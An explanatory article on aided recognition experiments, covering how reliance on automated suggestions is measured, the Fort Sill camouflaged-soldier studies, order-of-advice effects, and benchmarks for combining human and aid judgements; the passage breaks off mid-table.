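# Aided recognition tasks: experiments in which people judge an image, receive an automated suggestion and decide again

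## How an aided recognition trial works and what is measured

An aided recognition task is an experiment in which a person classifies an image (the first answer), sees what an automated aid suggests, and then gives a final answer. The image might be a patch of woodland that may hide a soldier, a pair of faces, an aircraft or a medical scan. The aid may be a working classifier or a simulation whose right and wrong answers the experimenter has set in advance. The experimenter knows the correct answer for every image and can compare it with the person's first and final answers. Researchers run these experiments to find out whether people rely on automation too much or too little, and the results come up in debates about military targeting, border control and medicine.

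Over-reliance means following the aid when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Parasuraman and Riley called these misuse and disuse in 1997, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) recount in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*; psychologists often call a general tendency to over-rely automation bias and a general tendency to under-rely algorithm aversion. Over-reliance and under-reliance describe behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, and someone may follow an aid they do not much trust because it saves time.

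### One trial from start to finish

*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018) describes a very simple version of the task, given to 46 volunteers. Two boxes of dots appear for 160 milliseconds on either side of a central cross. One box holds 200 + *d* dots and the other 200 − *d*, and the participant decides which holds more. A single click records both the first answer and the participant's confidence in it, on a scale from "100% sure left" to "100% sure right". The scale has no midpoint, so participants have to choose a side.

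In this experiment, after the participant gave a first answer, a face appeared on the screen and a recorded voice suggested the left or the right box, sometimes with "I'm sure" and sometimes with "I think". The participant then marked a final answer on the same scale, where a shaded marker still showed the first one. Half the participants heard a tone if their final answer was wrong. The other half got no feedback and went straight on to the next pair of boxes.

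The advisers in this task had human faces, but a computer generated everything they recommended. The sequence would be the same if a classifier's label replaced the face and voice. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, used this sequence with AI advisers and written profiles instead of images. Participants read a profile, made a prediction and rated their confidence, saw the AI's prediction with a short explanation, and then predicted and rated again. They also had to identify the features the AI had highlighted before they could go on. This check is useful because a person who keeps their first answer may have considered the suggestion and rejected it, or may not have read it.

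Some experiments skip the first answer and show the suggestion together with the problem. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured reliance on AI advice. Twenty collected a first answer and four showed the advice from the start; some did both. Without a first answer, a researcher cannot tell a person who followed the aid from one who would have given the same answer anyway. However, committing to an answer first may change how people treat the suggestion, which the experiments on camouflaged soldiers examine.

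### Where the format comes from, and why images suit it

The sequence of opinion, advice and revision comes from the judge-advisor system, which Sniezek and Buckley introduced in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making* (1995). The system has a judge, who makes the decision, and one or more advisers, who only recommend. According to Treffenstädt's *The Consequences of Disregarding Advice in Judge-Advisor Systems* (2017), Sniezek and Buckley wanted to study the common case in which one person takes advice and is then responsible for the decision. Most research on group decisions had looked at groups of equals, and research on individual decisions had left other people out.

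Sniezek and Buckley used real people as advisers. Many later experimenters replaced them with computer-generated numbers or answers from earlier studies. Critics object that such advisers cannot react to the judge. This matters much more in research on how people advise one another than in research on automated aids, where the subject is a machine's output. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) covered 143 articles from 2006 to 2020, about 82% of which reported laboratory experiments. In most experiments of this kind, participants cannot choose whether to receive advice, unlike staff in a workplace who can switch a tool off.

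According to Treffenstädt, one of the most robust findings in judge-advisor research is that judges give too little weight to advice and too much to their own opinion, even when the advice is a superior statistical forecast and they receive feedback on the outcomes. Recent research on AI advice has focused more on over-reliance. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 of the 22 studies reported a measure of over-reliance and eight reported a measure of under-reliance.

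Images suit these experiments for practical reasons. *General method*, a chapter of an Oxford thesis on advice-taking, sets out several of them for the dot task. Each trial takes seconds, so one session yields many. The experimenter can adjust the difficulty to each person. Advice is plausible because somebody else could have had a better look at a display that lasted 300 milliseconds. Novices can also learn the task almost at once, and the thesis experiments took most people between 10 and 30 minutes, including instructions and practice.

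Both the thesis and Pescetelli and Yeung controlled difficulty with a two-down, one-up staircase, in which two right answers in a row make the next trial harder and one wrong answer makes it easier. The difficulty settles where the chance of two right answers in a row is 50%. If *p* is the chance of one right answer, then *p*² = 0.5, so *p* is about 0.71. Holding everyone near 71% leaves plenty of wrong first answers for an aid to correct, and it means that differences in confidence between people do not merely reflect differences in skill. This control was impossible in the thesis's second task, in which people judged whether a historical event fell before or after a given year, because a question that baffled most participants could be easy for someone who had happened to read about the event.

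The same chapter acknowledges that people seldom ask for advice about what they have just seen, and that hundreds of rapid encounters with one adviser may magnify effects that would be small in ordinary life. The second point applies fully to automated aids, but the first applies less, because software that marks up scans or compares passport photographs gives advice about what people have just seen.

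### Four outcomes when person and aid disagree

When the only possible answers are "soldier" and "no soldier" and the person's first answer differs from the aid's suggestion, exactly one of the two is right. The person then keeps or changes the first answer, so there are four possible outcomes, depending on which answer was right and whether the person switched. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses this scheme, which comes from earlier work by Schemmer and colleagues.

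| | Person keeps the first answer | Person changes to the aid's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer right, aid wrong** | Correct self-reliance: final answer right | Over-reliance: final answer wrong |
| **First answer wrong, aid right** | Under-reliance: final answer wrong | Correct reliance on the aid: final answer right |

The scheme does not cover every case when there are three or more possible answers. In von Felten and colleagues' study, participants chose between a cold, influenza and dengue fever, so a person and an aid could disagree and both be wrong.

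The table excludes trials on which the first answer and the suggestion match. If a person answers "soldier", the aid suggests "soldier" and the person confirms "soldier", the record looks the same whether they deferred to the aid completely or ignored it. Nearly all the information about reliance therefore comes from disagreement trials, the only ones on which following the aid changes the answer.

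On agreement trials, a suggestion's influence appears as a change in confidence. The Oxford thesis used a scale from −55 (certain of the left box) to +55 (certain of the right) and measured influence as the distance a person's mark moved towards the suggestion. A person who goes from +20 to +30 after an adviser also picks the right-hand box has moved 10 points towards the advice without changing the answer. Disagreement trials usually leave more room for movement, since someone who starts at +42 can rise by only 13 points but can fall by 97. The thesis therefore caps the influence of a disagreeing suggestion at the room there was to rise, so that a fall from 42 to 2 counts as 13 and not as 40. The cap makes the two kinds of trial comparable, but it understates the most striking cases, in which someone abandons a near-certainty. It also cannot establish whether the suggestion caused the shift,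 because people may grow surer merely from having longer to think. Only a second-look control, in which people may revise their answer without having received a suggestion, can separate the effect of the suggestion from that of extra time.

### Switching rate and weight of advice

The switching rate is the share of trials on which the final answer differs from the first. It is hard to interpret without knowing which trials are in the denominator, and published definitions do not always make this clear. Tsuchiya and Baba define their "switch fraction" as the proportion of cases in which participants changed their answer to match the AI's, but do not specify which cases are in the denominator. For an income prediction task with a single AI adviser, they report a switch fraction of 54% and final agreement with the AI of 86%. These figures are consistent if the denominator includes only trials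 on which participants first disagreed with the AI. If people first disagreed on about 30% of profiles and switched on 54% of those, they would still disagree on about 14% at the end, which matches the reported 86% agreement.

Where the answer is a number, researchers can measure something finer, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

If a person first guesses 200 dots, receives a suggestion of 300 and settles on 240, they have moved 40 of a possible 100, so the weight is 40/100, or 0.4. A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it fully. If the advice equals the first answer, the denominator is zero and the trial is excluded. Researchers usually count a move away from the advice as 0 and a move beyond it as 1.

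Recognition is what *Is It Best to Have It All* (Chang, 2014) calls a choice task, as opposed to a judgment task, in which people give numerical estimates. When there are only two options, the weight of advice on a single trial can only be 0 or 1, and its average is the rate at which people switch on trials where their first answer differs from the suggestion. A usable figure therefore requires many trials, which is why many judge-advisor researchers prefer numerical estimates.

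### One hundred trials, counted five ways

The results depend heavily on the denominator used. In a hypothetical example, a participant judges 100 images, and the aid is right on 80 and wrong on 20.

On the 80 images where the aid is right, her first answer is right 60 times and wrong 20 times. She changes 12 of the wrong answers to the aid's and keeps the other 8. On the 20 images where the aid is wrong, her first answer is right 10 times, and she changes 6 of those 10 to the aid's wrong answer. On the other 10, she and the aid make the same mistake, and she keeps her answer. These counts are used to measure how often she over-relied on the aid.

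| What counts as over-reliance | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answer changed to the aid's wrong one (6) | all 100 trials | 6% |
| The same 6 | the 30 disagreement trials | 20% |
| The same 6 | the 20 wrong-advice trials | 30% |
| The same 6 | the 10 wrong-advice trials with a right first answer | 60% |
| Any final answer that matches the aid's wrong one (16) | the 20 wrong-advice trials | 80% |

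Raees and Papangelis give the formula behind the 20% in their appendix. The 80% follows from what they call the traditional view, which counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. The 60% comes from the scheme that von Felten and colleagues use. Researchers who use that scheme usually report the complement, relative self-reliance, the share of right first answers that people keep after wrong advice (here four of 10, or 0.4). The corresponding measure for right advice, relative AI reliance, is the share of wrong first answers that people change to the right answer after right advice (here 12 of 20, or 0.6).

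The 60% figure comes closest to what most people mean by over-reliance, because it covers only the trials on which her first answer was right and the aid was wrong. The 80% figure adds 10 trials on which she would have been wrong without any aid. The 6% figure may interest someone who wants to know the total harm, but it depends heavily on how often the aid errs. If the aid made half as many errors and she behaved the same way, the figure would halve too. The 60% figure rests on only 10 trials, so one different answer would move it by 10 points. Those trials may well also involve easier images than the aid's errors as a whole, since they include only images she first judged correctly.

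### Sensitivity and criterion

Percentages of right answers have another shortcoming. They mix up how well a person can tell two kinds of image apart with how readily that person gives one of the two answers. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the study of perception, separates these. It needs two rates. The hit rate is the share of images with a soldier that the person calls "soldier", and the false alarm rate is the share of images without a soldier that the person also calls "soldier". Then

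d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Sensitivity, d′, is 0 for someone who is guessing and rises as the person gets better at telling the two kinds of image apart. The criterion, c, is how much evidence the person needs before answering "soldier". It is positive for someone reluctant to give that answer, negative for someone inclined to give it, and 0 for someone who favors neither answer.

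For example, a person might judge 100 photographs, 50 of which show a soldier. Without an aid, the person finds 35 of the 50 soldiers and raises 10 false alarms. The hit rate is 0.70 and the false-alarm rate is 0.20, with z values of 0.524 and −0.842, so d′ = 1.37 and c = 0.16. With an aid, the person finds 40 soldiers and raises 15 false alarms. The rates are now 0.80 and 0.30, with z values of 0.842 and −0.524, so d′ is still 1.37, but c falls to −0.16.

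The aid has led this person to find five more soldiers by making them readier to answer "soldier". Their sensitivity has not changed, and neither has the share of right answers, which is 75% both times. Reporting only the hit rate would hide this and make the aid look like a success. Whether this greater readiness is good depends on how serious each kind of mistake is and on prevalence, the share of images that contain the target. If only 10 of the 100 photographs contained a soldier, the same rates would give 79 right answers without the aid and 71 with it.

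The formulas assume that the evidence in both kinds of image follows normal curves of equal spread. They also cannot be used with rates of exactly 0 or 1, where z is infinite, so researchers with few trials per person have to adjust such rates slightly.

### Whether the aid helps, whether people rely on it well, and why

Experiments of this kind can answer three different questions, and a good answer to one is often a poor guide to the others.

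Whether the aid helps is a matter of comparing final answers with an unaided baseline, that is, performance on comparable images without the aid. The invented participant was right on 70 images at first and on 76 at the end, so she seems to have gained. She would have done better still by accepting every suggestion, since the aid was right on 80. A team result above both the person alone and the aid alone is called complementary performance, and she falls short of it. (How well a person and an aid could do together in principle is something the coloured-dot experiments model.)

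She did not, however, rely on the aid appropriately. She switched on 12 of the 20 disagreements where the aid was right and on six of the 10 where it was wrong, which is 60% in both cases, so she showed no ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Her score rose only because the aid was right in two out of three disagreements, so even indiscriminate switching raised it. Real participants can be almost as indiscriminate. In Tsuchiya and Baba's income task with one AI adviser, relative AI reliance averaged 0.59 and relative self-reliance 0.49, which means that people switched to right advice 59% of the time and to wrong advice 51% of the time. When the same researchers asked other participants to predict whether defendants would reoffend, the figures were 36% and 27%. Those participants switched far less often but were hardly better at telling right advice from wrong.

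Neither comparison explains why people switch. Ibrahim and colleagues list possible causes, including mental shortcuts, limited time and interfaces that make it too easy to accept a suggestion. Researchers often add questionnaires about trust, but Raees and Papangelis point out that people can report high trust in a system that merely tends to agree with them. To identify causes, an experimenter has to vary something, as Pescetelli and Yeung did when they gave feedback to only half their participants.

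When nobody tells people who was right, they may judge an aid by how often it agrees with them. In a task with two possible answers, if a person is right with probability *a*, the aid is right with probability *b*, and their errors are independent, the two will agree on a share *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*) of trials. For a person who is right 70% of the time and an aid that is right 80% of the time, that share is 62%. Someone who took agreement as the measure of accuracy would therefore rate the aid below themselves, although it is more accurate, and would naturally rely on it too little.

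Pescetelli and Yeung found that people did somewhat better than this. Even without feedback, participants could tell more accurate advisers from less accurate ones, and the results fitted a model in which agreement counts for more when the person was already confident. Judging advisers this way went predictably wrong when the adviser's errors overlapped with the participant's, because a shared mistake looks like confirmation. An aid that fails on the same images as its user can therefore seem more reliable than it is.

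## Finding camouflaged soldiers: advice given before or after the first answer

Around the year 2000, psychologists working with the US Army Research Laboratory asked students to find camouflaged soldiers in photographs with an automated aid. Students appeared to over-rely on the aid in experiments where they saw its suggestion before answering, and to under-rely on it in experiments where they answered first. Mary Dzindolet, Linda Pierce, Hall Beck and their colleagues took this as indirect evidence that the order caused the difference. That evidence is weaker than it looks, although later experiments suggest that order does matter somewhat.

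### The Fort Sill slides

The experiments grew out of concern about friendly fire. *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2001) describes two new devices that let a gunner send a microwave or laser signal to a possible target, and a returned signal identifies the target as a friend. Such a device can prevent deaths only if gunners rely on it appropriately, which the researchers had reason to doubt. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the Army, mentions Gulf War soldiers who told interviewers that they had turned their automated systems off.

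The laboratory task was simpler than combat identification, since nobody had to tell friend from enemy. College students viewed about 200 slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, an Army post in Oklahoma. About half showed one soldier, in varying degrees of camouflage, and the rest showed only terrain. Each slide appeared for about three quarters of a second.

The experimenters told the students that a computer routine would scan each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. If this "contrast detector" found that a soldier was probably there, the word "present" appeared with a red circle. Otherwise, "absent" appeared with a green one. On the next screen, the students gave their own answer, with no time limit, and then rated their confidence on a five-point scale. The experimenters told them that missing a soldier was as serious a mistake as reporting one who was not there.

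In the 2001 experiment, 91 students judged 226 slides, either without an aid or with one that was right about 60, 75 or 90% of the time. Students who had an aid knew how reliable it was. At every level of reliability, they erred more often when the aid was wrong than when it was right. Overall, they erred 27% of the time when it was wrong, which the researchers called misuse, and 13% of the time when it was right, which they called disuse. In another of the group's experiments, the rates were 37% and 15%, and participants without an aid did better.

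The researchers used the confidence ratings to draw a curve of hits against false alarms, and took the area above the curve as the error rate instead of counting wrong answers. This area is the chance that a student would judge a slide without a soldier likelier to contain one than a slide with a soldier. It is close enough to an ordinary error rate for rough calculations.

### Choosing whose answers to be paid for

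In the answer-first experiments, which the group reported in 1999, students saw a slide, answered, rated their confidence and only then saw what the contrast detector had decided. They did not answer again. After 200 slides, the experimenters told some students how many errors they and the aid had made. The experimenters then offered every student cafeteria coupons worth $0.50 for each correct decision on ten randomly chosen trials. Each student chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or for the aid's.

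Most students chose their own decisions over the aid's. Dzindolet and colleagues report that 81% did so even after learning that the aid was far more accurate than they were. They also cite an experiment by Moes and others in which 67% of students ignored the aid's decisions after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had.

The students' written reasons suggest that distrust was only part of the explanation. In one experiment, 23% wrote that they trusted the aid less than themselves. Among students whose aid had made about as many errors as they had, 71% wrote that relying on it would not earn them more. They were right, so it is not useful to call their choice under-reliance. Others felt that their pay ought to depend on their own work, which one called more "fair". This reason was more common when the aid was another person (44%) than when it was a machine (17%).

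Choosing to rely on themselves also cost students little. If a student had made 40 errors in 200 trials and the aid had made 20, the student could expect to earn $4.00 from ten random trials by relying on themselves and $4.50 by relying on the aid. Someone might well give up 50 cents to be judged on their own performance.

The group later studied this motive directly. *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task* reports that people personally invested in their own unaided performance under-relied on automation more and over-relied on it less. The paper calls such competition with a machine a John Henry effect, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. It distinguishes errors of appraisal, in which someone misjudges whether they or the machine will do better, from errors of intent, such as when a student knows that the aid is better but still chooses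 their own answers.

### Trust after the aid makes a mistake

Students had high expectations of the contrast detector. Before starting, they estimated how many errors their aid would make in 200 trials. Those expecting help from the detector predicted about 14 on average, and those expecting help from a previous participant predicted about 46. Even a 90% reliable detector would make 20 errors, more than students predicted for it on average.

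In three experiments by Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002), nearly 275 students favoured automated aids over human ones in questionnaires but were more likely to under-rely on the automated aids in practice. The researchers proposed that people have a "perfect automation" schema, an assumption that machines hardly ever fail, so an error damages trust in a machine more than trust in a person, from whom people expect errors.

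*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three further studies of how students' trust in the aid changed as they gained experience with it. At first they considered it trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance even when the trust was unwarranted, and it did not make students better at recognising the aid's mistakes.

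*Factors that affect trust and reliance on an automated aid*, a 2006 dissertation, found that people trusted an aid less, and thought it less reliable, the more recent its errors were. It is still unclear how closely reported trust matches actual use of automation, according to Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*.

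### Whether the order explains the difference

Mosier and Skitka's 1996 account describes automation bias as using automated cues in place of careful searching and thinking. Dzindolet and colleagues argued that people can save themselves this effort by adopting a suggestion that comes first, but have already done the work if it comes after they answer. They argued that this explains why they found mostly misuse when the suggestion came first and mostly disuse when it came second.

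However, the two versions measured different things. The rates of 27% and 13% describe answers to individual slides, whereas the 81% describes a single choice, made after 200 slides, about whose answers would earn coupons. Students in the answer-first version could not revise their answers, so nobody knows how often they would have followed the aid. A student might have accepted its suggestion whenever they were unsure and still have wanted to be paid for their own performance.

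The gap between 27% and 13% is also poor evidence of over-reliance, because it could arise even if students ignored every suggestion, as long as the aid tended to err on hard slides. Suppose students err on 30% of hard slides and 10% of easy ones. If 85% of the slides the aid gets wrong are hard, students will err on 27% of them (0.85 × 30% + 0.15 × 10%). If only 15% of the slides the aid gets right are hard, students will err on 13% of those.

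This explanation fails if the experimenters spread the aid's errors evenly over easy and hard slides. The gap would then show that the suggestions influenced people, but not that they influenced people too much. A student who is right on 80% of slides when working alone, and who accepts every suggestion from a 90% reliable aid, errs on every slide where the aid is wrong and on none where it is right. By the researchers' measure, her misuse is 100% and her disuse is zero, yet her accuracy has risen from 80% to 90%.

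How often the aid is wrong also matters. The table applies the rates of 27% and 13% to 200 slides at each level of reliability. Its figures are only a rough guide, since the true rates may have differed somewhat between the three groups.

| Aid's reliability | Errors when the aid is wrong | Errors when the aid is right | Total errors | Errors if the student always followed the aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
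| 60% | 21.6 of 80 | 15.6 of 120 | 37.2 | 80 |
| 75% | 13.5 of 50 | 19.5 of 150 | 33.0 | 50 |
| 90% | 5.4 of 20 | 23.4 of 180 | 28.8 | 20 |

With the 90% reliable aid, students would have made over four times as many errors by rejecting right suggestions as by agreeing with wrong ones. They would have made fewer errors by accepting every suggestion. This looks like under-reliance, even though they saw the suggestion before answering. With the 60% reliable aid, most errors came from agreeing with wrong suggestions, but students were still far more accurate than the aid.

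A comparison with unaided people is more informative. In the experiment with rates of 37% and 15%, people without an aid did better, which is a good reason to think that the suggestions did harm. Earlier meta-analyses had estimated that an aid starts to help when it is about 70% reliable. Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, found that no single threshold fits the search for military vehicles. The threshold depended on whether the aid missed targets or raised false alarms, how far away the targets were, and whether people had to detect a vehicle or identify its type.

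### Experiments that varied only the order

A fair test assigns people to receive advice either before or after their first answer and measures the same thing in both groups. Green and Chen did this in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), though with written profiles rather than images. They asked 1,156 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested or miss their court date if released before trial, and 732 people to predict whether borrowers would default on loans. One randomly assigned group saw a statistical model's risk estimate with each profile. Another made a prediction, saw the estimate and predicted again. A third never saw the estimates.

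Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 minus the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so a perfect prediction scored 1.

| Average score | Defendants | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| No estimate | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| Estimate shown at once | 0.774 | 0.802 |
| Final prediction after answering first | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| Model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

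The advantage of answering first was small but statistically significant in both tasks. For defendants, the answer-first group closed 60% of the gap between unaided people and the model, and the group that saw the estimate immediately closed 46%. For loans, the figures were 82% and 68%. Answering first does not seem to have made people disregard the model. The model was more accurate than they were, so disregarding it should have lowered their scores. Across the experiment's conditions, scores were higher where people matched the model's estimate more often.

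Answering first did not, however, make people better at choosing when to follow the model. They did not rely on it more for the cases it predicted better in either order. Green and Chen also found that showing people the outcome after every case made them less accurate. Each outcome was yes or no, and many people responded by predicting 0% or 100%. The Fort Sill researchers, by contrast, had reduced under-reliance by giving people feedback that the aid performed better than they did.

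Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing functions, interface features that push people to think before they accept a suggestion. These reduced over-reliance more than simply explaining the AI's recommendations did. One design, which required people to give an answer before seeing the AI's, reduced reliance on wrong advice. People tended to perform better with the designs they liked and trusted less. The designs most helped people who score high on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone enjoys effortful thinking.

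*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed evidence about images. The researchers asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check each of 40 dog X-rays for 33 possible findings, such as signs of disease. An AI tool flagged likely findings. Eleven radiologists saw the flags from the start, and eight saw them only after recording provisional answers, which they could then revise. The researchers balanced the two groups for experience.

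Radiologists who saw the flags from the start identified 71% of the flagged findings, compared with 65% for those who answered first. The difference was significant only at the study's lenient threshold of 0.1 (p = 0.07). It came almost entirely from findings not critical to the animal's health, where the rates were 76% and 65%. For critical findings, the rates were 67% and 65%.

The answer-first group changed only 70 of its 10,560 answers, which Fogliato and colleagues put at 5% of the cases in which the first answer differed from the AI's. Of these changes, 47 added a finding that the AI had flagged. The AI flagged about 11% of all findings, or roughly 1,160 of those this group assessed. The 47 changes therefore raised the share of flagged findings that the group identified by about 4 percentage points, from 61% to 65%. Seeing the flags at once raised the other group's share by 10 points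 if that group would also have identified 61% unaided, but this is a considerable assumption with groups of 11 and eight people.

Following the AI more closely had little effect on accuracy, which was 91% for the group that saw the flags at once and 90% for the answer-first group. On the findings where radiologists were expected to disagree least, the group that saw the flags at once was more accurate when the AI was right (96% against 94%) and less accurate when it was wrong (62% against 66%). The AI alone was right 94% of the time across all findings, so both groups would have scored higher by accepting all its answers. The order affected how much they under-relied on the AI, but neither group over-relied on it overall.

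Other results are mixed. Fogliato and colleagues mention an earlier experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, that detected no effect of order on reliance or performance. *First Impressions* (2026) examined AI summaries of customer reviews. The summaries influenced people most when they were negative and came before the reviews. When they came afterwards, people often did not revise their opinion. Ignoring the summary may be reasonable in that case, because someone who has just read the reviews has little to learn from it, whereas an aid can detect something a person has missed in a photograph.

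Together, these experiments make it likely that people follow an aid somewhat less if they answer first. They do not support the stronger inference from Fort Sill, that the order of answer and advice determines whether people rely on an aid too much or too little.

### What a required first answer does

A first answer gives researchers a baseline for each trial, but it may not show how well people would do without the aid, because they may have learned from its earlier suggestions. In Green and Chen's experiment, the answer-first group's first predictions scored 0.772 for defendants and 0.799 for loans, compared with 0.750 and 0.757 for people who never saw the model's estimates. About 70% of the group's final advantage over unaided people for defendants, and 75% for loans, was therefore present before they saw the estimate for the case in question. Comparing only first and final answers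 would have missed most of this benefit, so researchers also need a separate group without an aid.

A first answer may also commit people to a view. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) analysed 206 trials, from 27 participants, in which the person's first answer differed from the AI's. Each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of adopting the AI's answer by 0.58. If people at one level of confidence switched half the time, those one level higher would switch about 37% of the time. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so the pattern does not just reflect confident people being correct more often. It cannot separate the effect of commitment from that of confidence, because people who felt sure might have resisted the suggestion just as much without recording an answer first.

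People who answer before seeing advice may still change their answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts assessed a case, received AI advice and assessed it again. Their average weight of advice was 0.51, which means they moved about halfway towards the AI's assessment. Moving that far can be sensible when the advice is good, though the paper treats it as a sign of bias. The experts appeared to rely on the AI more under time pressure. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants also answered first, and in the income task they switched in more than half of the cases where they disagreed with the advice.

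The design of the second step may partly explain why the radiologists' 5% is so different. Tsuchiya and Baba required everyone to enter a new prediction, whereas the radiologists could leave their answers unchanged and had to reopen an examination covering 33 findings to change them. The extra step did not noticeably lengthen the work. The median time per image was 152 seconds in the answer-first group and 139 in the other, and the averages were almost equal. But radiologists who answered first called the AI useful for only 17% of images, compared with 36% in the other group, and often spent little time on its output.

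Finally, requiring a first answer stops people from relying on the aid without looking at the image, though it cannot guarantee that they look carefully. In the radiology experiment, every finding was set to "no" and 0% likely by default, and about three quarters of the likelihood estimates stayed at 0%. Some of these recorded a judgement that nothing was there, but others may have come from radiologists who did not bother to change the default. Even when everyone looks carefully, researchers cannot tell how often people would have accepted the suggestion without looking if they had been allowed to. Answer-first experiments may therefore underestimate over-reliance on tools that show their suggestions from the start.

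## Judging coloured dots: how well a person and an aid could do together

Many experiments find that people do better with an aid than without one, but this finding is weak on its own because it doesn't show how much better they should have done. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) asked volunteers to judge whether blue or orange dominated a random pattern of dots. In the first of their three experiments, volunteers were right about 84% of the time alone and about 90% of the time with an aid, assuming equal numbers of blue and orange images. The aid alone was right 93% of the time, so volunteers would have scored higher by always copying it.

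The volunteers could in principle have scored higher than 93%, because a person and an aid that err on different images can do better together than either alone. Bartlett and McCarley therefore calculated how well each volunteer would have done under seven ways of combining the two judgements, some ideal and some very crude, and compared these benchmarks with the actual scores.

### Three experiments with a simulated aid

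The three experiments had 40, 37 and 36 volunteers, recruited at Flinders University in South Australia. Bartlett and McCarley excluded five whose unaided d′ was below 0.5, which left 108. In the cover story, the volunteers were geologists sorting a fictional mineral into an orange and a blue strain. Each image was 256 by 256 pixels, and each pixel had a 52% chance of taking the dominant colour.

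After 100 practice trials, each volunteer judged 100 images alone and 100 with the aid, in an order that varied from person to person. On aided trials, the suggestion appeared for one second, followed by the image, which stayed on the screen until the volunteer answered. Volunteers were told after every trial whether they had been right. Because they gave no answer before seeing the suggestion, these experiments cannot produce a switching rate. They instead compare each person's aided score with a prediction based on that person's unaided baseline.

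The aid was a simulation. On each trial, a computer drew a number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1.5 for orange images and −1.5 for blue ones. A positive number produced the suggestion "orange" and a negative number "blue". This gives a d′ of 3 and an accuracy of 93%, which was stated in the instructions. According to the cover story, the aid tested the sample's chemistry, so volunteers had a reason to think it could detect something they could not see.

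In the first experiment, each suggestion came with a rating, which was the size of the number drawn, as in "Orange 2.14". Volunteers knew that a higher rating meant the aid was more likely to be right, but not by how much. A suggestion rated 2.14 would be right about 99.8% of the time, and one rated 0.2 about 65%. The second experiment left out the rating. The third restored it and added a score, with five points for each right answer and minus five for each wrong one.

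### Ways of combining two judgements

The best possible method is optimal weighting. Suppose the person and the aid each have a number for how strongly the evidence favours orange, scaled so that its random variation has a standard deviation of 1. The averages for orange and blue images then lie d′ apart. If someone adds the two numbers with weights *a* and *b*, the averages of the sum lie *a* × d′person + *b* × d′aid apart. If the two sources vary independently, the sum has a standard deviation of √(*a*² + *b*²). Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives the team's d′. It is highest when each weight is proportional to that source's sensitivity, which gives

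d′ = √(d′person² + d′aid²)

Uniform weighting gives both sources the same weight, so that

d′ = (d′person + d′aid) ÷ √2

The two formulas agree when the person and the aid are equally sensitive. *Haptic communication optimises joint decisions and affords implicit confidence sharing*, which applies the second formula to pairs of people, notes that equal weighting beats the better partner only if their sensitivities are similar. The weaker partner must have more than about 41% of the stronger one's sensitivity for the pair to do better.

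Neither method is available when the aid gives only a yes or a no. For that case Robinson and Sorkin proposed the contingent criterion model in 1985. In this model, the person needs less evidence to answer "orange" after the aid suggests orange, and more after it suggests blue. If *h* and *f* are the aid's own hit and false alarm rates, with orange as the target, then

team hit rate = *h* × (person's hit rate after "orange") + (1 − *h*) × (person's hit rate after "blue")

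team false alarm rate = *f* × (person's false alarm rate after "orange") + (1 − *f*) × (person's false alarm rate after "blue")

The team's d′ follows from these two rates in the usual way. When both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the best criterion after a suggestion is

c = ln[(1 − *p*) ÷ *p*] ÷ d′person

where *p* is the chance that the image is orange, given the suggestion. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later experiment by McCarley's group, derives the best achievable score from these formulas.

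The remaining rules are cruder:

- **Best decides.** The more sensitive of the two makes every decision, so the team's d′ is simply the higher one.
- **Either one.** The team answers "orange" if the person or the aid does. (Bartlett and McCarley call this the no/no model, because a "blue" answer requires both to choose blue.)
- **Probability matching.** When they disagree, the person follows the aid with a probability equal to its reliability, *R*. The team's hit rate is *R* × the aid's hit rate + (1 − *R*) × the person's, and the same formula gives the false alarm rate. The name comes from guessing games, in which people often choose an option as frequently as it wins instead of always choosing the likelier winner.
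- **Coin flip.** When they disagree, the person follows the aid half the time. The team's hit and false alarm rates are the averages of the two members' rates.

For example, suppose a person has a d′ of 1.5, an aid has a d′ of 2.95, and neither favours one colour. Alone, the person is right 77.3% of the time and the aid 93%. Under probability matching, the team's hit rate is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.773 = 0.919 and its false alarm rate is 0.081. The z values are 1.40 and −1.40, so the team's d′ is 2.80. The table gives the results for all seven rules when orange and blue images are equally common.

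| Way of combining | Team's d′ | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | 3.31 | 95.1% |
| Uniform weighting | 3.15 | 94.2% |
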